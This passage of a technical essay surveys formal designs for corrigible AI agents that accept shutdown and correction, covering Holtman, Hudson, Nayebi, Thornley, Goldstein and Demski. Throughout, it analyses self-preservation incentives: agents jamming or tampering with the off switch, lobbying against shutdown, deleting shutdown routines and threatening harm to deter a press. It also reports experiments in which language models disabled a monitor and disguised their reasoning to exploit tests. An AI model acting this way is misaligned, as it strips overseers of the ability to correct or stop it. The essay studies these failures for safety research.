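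But the robot will buy the rigged ticket again. If a safe shutdown is worth 0, the ticket and the arm together are worth 0.75 × 999,999, or about 750,000. The robot acts as if it could give any ticket a 75% chance of winning by having the arm press the button when the ticket loses. Arbital's example is an asteroid with a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. An agent of this kind would take control of the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hit, as though this would reduce the chance of an impact to 25%.

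Armstrong's version therefore repairs the lottery case but not the loss of shutdown behaviour, and fixed weights do the reverse. With fixed weights, the programmers must also decide how much shutdown behaviour is worth. With these weights and utilities, the robot would give up to 333,333 units of $U_N$ to include the landing routine. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying correctable, but don't answer the question. They warn only that "at all costs" would be a bad answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

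## Designs for agents that accept correction and stay that way

Neither Armstrong's random event nor fixed weights removed both faults of utility indifference. For every later design, we can ask whether the agent keeps the procedure its designers gave it, whether it avoids both blocking and provoking the correcting signal, and whether it builds successors that do the same. Two results limit how well any design can do.

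### Betting on a shutdown

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* considers an agent with a utility function $U$ that is supposed not to care whether some event happens, such as its own shutdown. It shows that two conditions conflict:

- *Sane pure bets.* If two actions lead to the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected $U$.
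- *Weak indifference.* If one action has a higher expected $U$ than another given a shutdown, and also given no shutdown, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the chance of shutdown.

An agent that violates weak indifference will sometimes give up utility just to make a shutdown more or less likely.

The proof uses a war between two countries as its example, but the same numbers apply to the robot courier. Suppose the robot can take a quiet route or a noisy one. Its owner presses the button with probability 10% after the quiet route and 90% after the noisy one. The robot also bets on whether she will press it, and it is charged a fee of 0.1 if it bets on the outcome that its chosen route makes likely.

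| Route and bet | $U$ if she presses | $U$ if she doesn't | Chance of a press | Expected $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, bet on a press | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Quiet, bet on no press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Noisy, bet on no press | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Noisy, bet on a press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

By sane pure bets, the robot prefers the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. By weak indifference, it prefers the third row to the second, because the third is better by 0.1 whether or not she presses the button. For the same reason, it prefers the first row to the fourth. Its preferences are therefore circular. A similar problem exists for any utility function that doesn't assign the same value to everything.

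Weakening the indifference condition doesn't help much. Suppose we require only that the robot be indifferent between two actions with the same expected $U$ given a press and the same expected $U$ given no press. Suppose also that action A has higher expected $U$ than B in both cases, and that a third action C has A's expected utilities but B's chance of a press. Sane pure bets makes the robot prefer C to B, and the weaker condition makes it indifferent between A and C. The robot therefore prefers A to B, so weak indifference still holds.

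The result rules out agents that satisfy both conditions in every problem and have no circular preferences, but it doesn't rule out corrigible agents altogether. The agent that Soares and colleagues studied gives up sane pure bets. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if the button will almost certainly be pressed and the bet doesn't affect whether it is.

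We may not want sane pure bets anyway. A commenter on the proof imagines an AI meant to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence quickly and also makes people love the AI. Nobody will press the shutdown button in either case, so under sane pure bets the AI would prefer the virus, even though the virus prevents shutdown by changing the people who might press the button.

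### Correction towards any goal

Alex Turner found another limit in a small model. An agent starts at place B and has ten steps to move around. If it disables correction at once, it can move freely between A, B and C. Otherwise people correct it, and it has to go to A. Its reward depends only on where it ends up.

An agent that has disabled correction can still go to A, so allowing correction is never strictly better than disabling it. If the three places have different rewards, the two options tie only when A has the highest reward, as it does in a third of the orderings. If the reward can also depend on whether somebody corrected the agent, there are four possible endings, and allowing correction is strictly best in a quarter of the orderings.

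Designers usually don't know in advance which correction they will want to make. Suppose they want the agent to let them send it to A, B or C. If the reward depends only on where the agent ends up, allowing correction is at least tied for best in all three cases only if every place has the same reward. The agent then has no reason to do anything. Designers could instead reward every corrected ending more than every uncorrected one. That works as long as people would correct the agent by default. If people would leave it alone unless it manipulated them, the same rewards give it a reason to manipulate them.

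This argument assumes that the agent maximises a function of the final outcome, that this function stays the same however the environment works, and that the agent can't influence which correction people choose. Designers can avoid its conclusion by rewarding whole histories, which lets them penalise the act of disabling correction, though Turner considers this a hacky prohibition. They can also use a reward that depends on how the environment works. One such method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. The agent is therefore penalised for disabling correction if people would correct an inactive agent, and for manipulating people if they would leave an inactive agent alone. Turner says this works in a fairly narrow range of situations.

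### Compensation from the moment of the press

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, kept the idea of compensating the agent for a shutdown but calculated the compensation differently. If somebody presses the button when the world is in state $x$, the agent receives

$$f(x)=V_N(x)-V_S(x).$$

Here $V_N(x)$ is the utility that an agent maximising the normal utility function could expect from $x$ onwards, and $V_S(x)$ is the corresponding value for an agent maximising the shutdown function. This formula calculates the compensation from the button press itself, whereas the 2015 formula calculated it from the action before the press. By the time of the press, the robot's lottery ticket has already lost, so the compensation includes no winnings and the robot gains nothing from an arm that presses the button after a loss.

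Holtman tested the formula in a simulated car factory. The agent gets 2 for each petrol car it builds until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 for each one afterwards. Electric cars are always worth 1. In each of 25 steps, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If the agent doesn't lobby, they press it after step 6. Without compensation, an agent that could delay the press by two steps each time it lobbied put it off for the whole run. With compensation, the agent never lobbied at any of the five levels of influence shown. It built petrol cars for six steps, then electric cars.

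The new formula also gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown behaviour. Suppose that deleting the robot's shutdown routine would raise the value of a normal day from 10 to 10.01. After a press, a robot without the routine would do harm worth −100 by the shutdown function, while a proper shutdown is worth 0. Under the 2015 formula, the compensation rises by 100 to offset the harm, so the robot deletes the routine. The new formula instead uses $V_S(x)$, the value that a robot maximising the shutdown function could achieve, which is still 0. The robot without the routine would therefore get 10.01 − 100 = −89.99 after a press. If the chance of a press is 20%, deleting the routine lowers the robot's expected utility from 10 to about −10, so it keeps the routine.

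An agent will still give up this protection if it gains enough by doing so. With these numbers, the robot would delete the routine if the chance of a press were below one in 10,000. In the factory, when somebody offers the agent extra petrol cars to remove the compensation from its own reward function, it refuses four cars but accepts six. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. With a very high penalty, the agent may use a lot of resources to protect itself from unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes, and anybody can extort a couple of cars from it by threatening to alter its function.

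The formula doesn't protect equipment that the agent will need only after a press. If the robot builds drones that can't land, even a perfectly obedient robot couldn't land them, so $V_S(x)$ falls and the compensation makes up for the loss. In the simulation, the agent wouldn't give up a single car to stop a process that would later destroy its ability to build electric cars. Holtman's remedy is to add a large penalty whenever $V_S(x)$ drops below a threshold. The penalty applies whether or not anybody has pressed the button, so it doesn't give the agent a reason to change the time of the press.

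Under three conditions, Holtman proves that the agent acts before a press exactly like one that maximises the normal function (with this penalty included), and afterwards exactly like one that maximises the shutdown function:

- Among its best actions there is always one that leaves its reward function intact.
- Rewards don't depend on which reward function is installed in the agent.
- The physical world doesn't respond to which function is installed either.

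The last two conditions are forms of fairness. If the world can respond to the installed function, the agent has a motive to build a device that would cripple any agent with the shutdown function installed. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage". The device never operates, but it lowers $V_S(x)$ in the agent's calculation and so raises the compensation. The agent then lobbies for an earlier press. A revised formula removes this motive by using a hypothetical agent that behaves differently with the same function installed. This formula requires only a version of the first condition.

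The theorem doesn't prevent all interference with the button. In the simulation, the agent pressed or disabled the button if doing so would raise production by 1%, but left it alone if doing so would reduce production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to tamper with. For instance, the agent could require a steady stream of signed permission messages and treat their absence as a press. Holtman's agent does not satisfy weak indifference, one of the conditions in the impossibility proof. If a press makes it lose a bet, the bet is still lost in state $x$, so it uses the true chance of a press when betting, and it will take the noisy route to win a bet on a press.

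Successors are the weakest part of the design. With the threshold penalty, the agent builds a second petrol-car plant that it can stop rather than one that it can't. But if the plant makes only engines, the shutdown function doesn't count its output, and nothing in the design requires an off switch. Holtman relies on agents usually wanting to control their helpers for their own purposes, but such an agent might well keep control of a helper without letting people stop it.

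### Acting as if it would refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation*, which Rubi Hudson revised in August 2026, starts by giving the agent an easy way to refuse correction. Every action consists of a base action and a choice to accept or reject any update that arrives through an approved channel. If refusing costs nothing, there is no point in spending anything on jamming the button. The design then removes the reason to refuse. The agent's reward for an action is

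$$R_C(s,a)=Q(s,a,\text{reject})+\delta\cdot[\text{accept}].$$

$Q(s,a,\text{reject})$ is the agent's prediction of how well it would achieve the original goal if it took base action $a$ in state $s$ and rejected updates. The agent receives this amount as reward whether it accepts or rejects updates, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. It cares only about the reward for its present action, and it gets that reward before carrying out the action.

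For the robot with three morning options, let a shutdown be worth 0 by the original goal and let the bonus be 0.1:

| Base action | Original goal, reject | Original goal, accept | New reward, reject | New reward, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Jam the button | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.1 |
| Drive erratically | 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9.1 |

If the robot couldn't refuse, it would jam the button to get 9 instead of 8. With the new reward, it leaves the button alone and accepts a shutdown.

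*Corrigibility Transformation* defines a goal as corrigible if guaranteeing that the goal would survive approved updates never changes which actions are best. Its main theorem is that the new goal meets this definition and does as well by the original goal as the original agent would, up to the first request for an update. The theorem assumes that the original goal assigns no value to which goal the agent has, and that the world responds to the agent's actions rather than its goals, which is the fairness condition again. The paper also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal if approved updates can't replace it.

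This agent also gives up weak indifference. It ignores how an update would change its goal, but not the update's other consequences. If it has bet on a press, $Q$ includes the winnings, so the robot may drive noisily to collect them.

The agent's reasons to remain as it is have a similar gap. According to one of the theorems, the agent has no incentive to change its goal to get easier rewards, because any change comes too late to affect the reward for the present action. But $Q$ is calculated as if the agent would pursue the *original* goal from now on, so if the robot could turn itself back into an agent with that goal, doing so would not change $Q$. If the change also freed some memory, the robot would make it, and would then refuse every correction.

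An extension for successors could close the gap. It lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of agents it creates, so that correctable successors are no worse by the original goal. It also imposes a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating an agent that isn't correctable. If turning back into the original agent counts as creating such an agent, the robot won't do it. But the theorem assumes a known list of actions that create uncorrectable agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests approximating the list with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, and leaves a full definition to others.

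The experiments measure how agents behave and do not test these guarantees. In one small grid world, an agent had to disable an unapproved shutdown signal but accept an approved one on its way to a target. The transformed agent usually did this, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In another, an agent picking fruit received an update if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. Agents given a large reward for being updated did about as well overall as transformed agents, but they often walked past ripe fruit to get updated.

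The third experiment used three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to do this. When they could disable the monitor and their instructions were only to pass the tests, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. This fell to 1.0% when their instructions described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still tried to exploit the tests 92% of the time, as intended, because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction without changing its original goal. But the models only received a description of the transformed goal in a prompt, so the experiment shows that they can follow such an instruction, not whether training would give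 a model the goal itself.

The design could also make matters worse if the training failed. The agent has to be able to refuse updates, or at least predict accurately what would happen if it did, so an agent that ended up with its original goal would have a convenient way to refuse.

### Ranking obedience above usefulness

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with another impossibility result. According to this result, no single reward function meets all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards and can switch itself off for a reward of 0 forever. It can also rewire itself to receive a constant reward more than twice the normal maximum, and some catastrophic states give it positive rewards.

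Only an agent like the hedonistic one of Everitt and colleagues has an incentive to rewire itself. But a realistic agent would prefer a catastrophe that brings it positive rewards to being switched off.

Nayebi's alternative scores five things separately: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. The scores have weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\alpha_3>\alpha_4>\alpha_5$, with gaps large enough that usefulness can never outweigh a safety score. The basic model has one round, in which the assistant can act at once and disable the switch, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the assistant off.

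Suppose usefulness ranges from −1 to 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Acting without approval changes the score for waiting from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 20. It can add at most 19, with 12 from a lie, 5 from an irreversible effect and 2 from usefulness. So the assistant waits. Nayebi proves more generally that if the gaps between weights are suitable, every best policy waits, preserves the switch, says only true things, has the least possible impact, and is as useful as it can be within those limits.

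The assistant waits because the designers reward waiting directly and heavily, not because they keep the scores separate, since the scores are still combined into a single weighted sum. This approach is reasonable, but it works only if the scores measure what they are supposed to. The truthfulness score, for example, depends only on whether each sentence is true, so an assistant that mentioned only the facts in favour of its plan would get full marks.

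Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when scores and planning are slightly wrong. If the assistant's total score is off by at most $\varepsilon_m$ and its planning loses at most $\varepsilon_c$, the probability that it acts without waiting, lies or has an irreversible effect is at most $C(\varepsilon_c+4\varepsilon_m)$, where $C$ depends on the gaps. If an irreversible effect lowers the relevant score by at least half a point before weighting, $C$ is 3.2 for the weights above. If both errors are 0.01, the bound then allows a failure probability of up to 16%. Larger gaps reduce $C$, but a larger weight also magnifies any error in the score it multiplies.

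A further theorem extends the bound to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. Among these designs, this result addresses successors most directly, though it again requires accurate scores. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible. An efficient randomised check is possible, however, over a fixed, finite number of steps.

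Nayebi has called the work both the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game and the first implementable framework for it. The first description is accurate only if one accepts the scores as given.

### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. He calls a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown, a *trajectory*. His proposed agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST).

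"No preference" here means that the agent chooses at random, which differs from assigning equal utility. If the robot valued a short day and a long day equally, adding one delivery to the long day would make it prefer the long one. Under POST, the robot still has no preference between the two days after the addition, although it prefers the improved long day to the original. Its preferences are therefore *incomplete*, and no single utility function can represent them.

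Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the robot's day is worth 4 if its owner shuts it down at noon and 10 if she doesn't. Jamming the button would reduce these values to 3 and 9 and make a shutdown at noon very unlikely. The robot doesn't count the lower chance of shutdown as a benefit, and jamming is worse by 1 for each length of day, so the robot leaves the button alone. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up value to cause a shutdown.

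Every option must leave some chance, however small, of each length. If jamming made a shutdown at noon impossible, the two options would no longer allow the same lengths. The robot would then have no preference between them and might jam the button at random.

Ignoring the probabilities also leads to bad bets. If the robot gives each length of day the same weight, it will accept a bet that wins 3 if it runs all day and loses 2 if its owner shuts it down, even if the chance of a shutdown is 99% and the bet loses 1.95 on average. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises the more serious objection that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. For example, the robot might have a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run after it receives the command. If preparing for tomorrow would gain it 5 in that case and lose it 1 otherwise, it will prepare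 for tomorrow instead of shutting down cleanly.

An agent with incomplete preferences might also want to complete them. Suppose the robot expects a good long day and somebody offers it a short day instead. The robot has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then trade the short day for a long day slightly worse than the one it gave up. An agent that foresees such trades has a reason to prevent them, and it could do so by permanently settling how it ranks days of different lengths.

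Thornley replies that the robot can use resolute choice instead. If it plans never to end up with a worse long day than the one it began with, it avoids the loss without ranking long days against short ones. The theorem that stable agents maximise expected utility doesn't cover such a robot, because its choices depend on more than its current options.

Completing its preferences could even look like a bad idea to the robot. A version of it that preferred long days would jam the button, and so get 3 and 9 instead of 4 and 10. The present robot ignores the change in the chance of a shutdown and counts only the loss of 1, so it would refuse to complete its preferences unless doing so brought some other benefit worth more than 1. But if the new version would never have a chance to influence the button at a loss, the present robot has no such reason to refuse, and a small saving in memory would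 be enough to persuade it.

Thornley and his colleagues trained simple agents to choose randomly between trajectory lengths by reducing their reward when they repeatedly chose the same one, and the method worked well in that setting. But POST doesn't determine what the agent will build. If a robot builds a helper that keeps working after the robot has stopped, the robot's own trajectory is no longer than before, so its lack of preference about its own shutdown gives it no reason to let people shut down the helper.

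### Giving weight to future goals

Simon Goldstein's design keeps the agent's preferences complete but has it maximise the expected satisfaction of its present and future utility functions together, so being given a new goal is not simply a loss. Giving weight to her later tastes had a similar effect for Anna. The design draws on Richard Pettigrew's 2019 work on how people should choose when their values will change.

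The outcome depends on how the designers compare satisfaction under different functions. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to its present function, under which a shutdown is worth 0, and the function it will have after a press, under which a shutdown is worth 10. A shutdown is then worth 5 overall. At exactly that value, the robot with its original morning options is indifferent between leaving the button alone and jamming it. If a shutdown were worth 30 under the later function, it would be worth 15 overall, and the robot would drive erratically to get itself shut down.

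Goldstein recognises this danger in an agent that gives itself goals that are easy to satisfy. He suggests penalising either this "sweetening" of the utility function or effort in general. A penalty for sweetening requires a way to tell which of two goals is easier to satisfy, and people may sometimes want to correct an agent by giving it an easier goal. A penalty on effort doesn't have that problem, but it also discourages useful work. The agent has a reason to make its successors correctable only if it gives weight to the goals that people will later want those successors to have.

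### Trusting the overseers

Demski and colleagues propose treating corrigibility as a kind of trust, extending their notion of trust between one agent at two different times to an AI and its overseers. An AI that jams a button its overseers might press fixes their choice in advance, much as an agent that drills a reflex into itself fixes its own later choice. An AI that trusts its overseers would not want to fix their choices this way.

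Their longest theorem on updateless agents would carry over if the AI held beliefs about its overseer that correspond to the theorem's assumptions about the agent's later self:

- Forcing the overseer's decision is worth no more than having her make the same decision freely.
- She chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, by the AI's own utility function and prior.
- Her choice will be worth at least as much as any particular decision the AI could force on her.
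- Her best decision, judged on its own, is also the one that fits best with what the AI is about to do.

An AI is unlikely to believe all this, and would often be wrong if it did. People make mistakes, and they may press a shutdown button because they don't share the AI's utility function. If the AI's function is wrong and the overseer's is right, the AI will see a good correction as a bad choice. The theorem covers an overseer who serves the AI's goals better than the AI could by controlling her, so it leaves out this case, which is the one that worried Soares and colleagues.

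Trust is more plausible if the AI is uncertain what it should value and thinks people know more about this than it does. Suppose the robot is considering a new route. There is an 80% chance the route is fine, which is worth 10, and a 20% chance it is harmful, which is worth −20. Not taking it is worth 0. Taking it without asking is worth 4 on average. If the owner always stops the robot when the route is harmful and never when it is fine, letting her decide is worth 8 on average. If she is wrong with probability $e$ whether the route is fine or harmful, letting her decide is worth $8-12e$, so the robot does better to defer to her as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time.

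This kind of deference depends on the robot's model being right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes scenarios in which programmers' errors in specifying the possible reward functions remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, if the robot's model leaves out the possibility of harm, the robot learns nothing from being stopped and loses 10 units of utility. Carey argues that people most need the command to work when the programmers have made a mistake.

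Deference can also end without any mistake. Suppose the robot investigates the route and lowers its estimate of the chance of harm to 2%. Taking the route is now worth 9.4, while deferring to an owner who is wrong 10% of the time is worth about 8.8. The robot stops deferring because it no longer expects her judgment to improve on its own. This is harmless if its estimates are sound, but people would most want the off switch when its estimates are wrong.

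An updateless robot, which chooses by its prior, can defer in the same way. If $e$ is 10%, the policy "stop if she presses the button, otherwise go on" has an expected value of 6.8 under the prior, against 4 for ignoring her, so the robot stops when she presses the button. It can also make its deference depend on her record, since its memory is part of its observation. But its prior determines what it can learn from any record or correction. If the prior rules out that she knows better about some question, no number of presses will make the robot defer to her on it. Correcting the prior itself is even harder, because the robot uses the uncorrected prior to decide whether to accept the correction.

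Choosing by the prior also brings back the side effects that mattered with predictors. Suppose the owner can foresee how the robot will respond to a press and will only switch on a robot that would obey. An updateless robot then has a reason to obey even if it would rather carry on when the time comes. Now suppose instead that she has already switched it on, its goal is fixed, and she won't press the button if she expects the robot to wreck the van in response. If the robot's policy is to wreck the van, she never presses, which is worth 10 to the robot instead of 8. A CDT robot without such a commitment would have no reason to wreck the van once she had pressed. The updateless robot would have adopted the policy from the start, and the theorems on updateless agents imply that it would see no reason to remove that policy.
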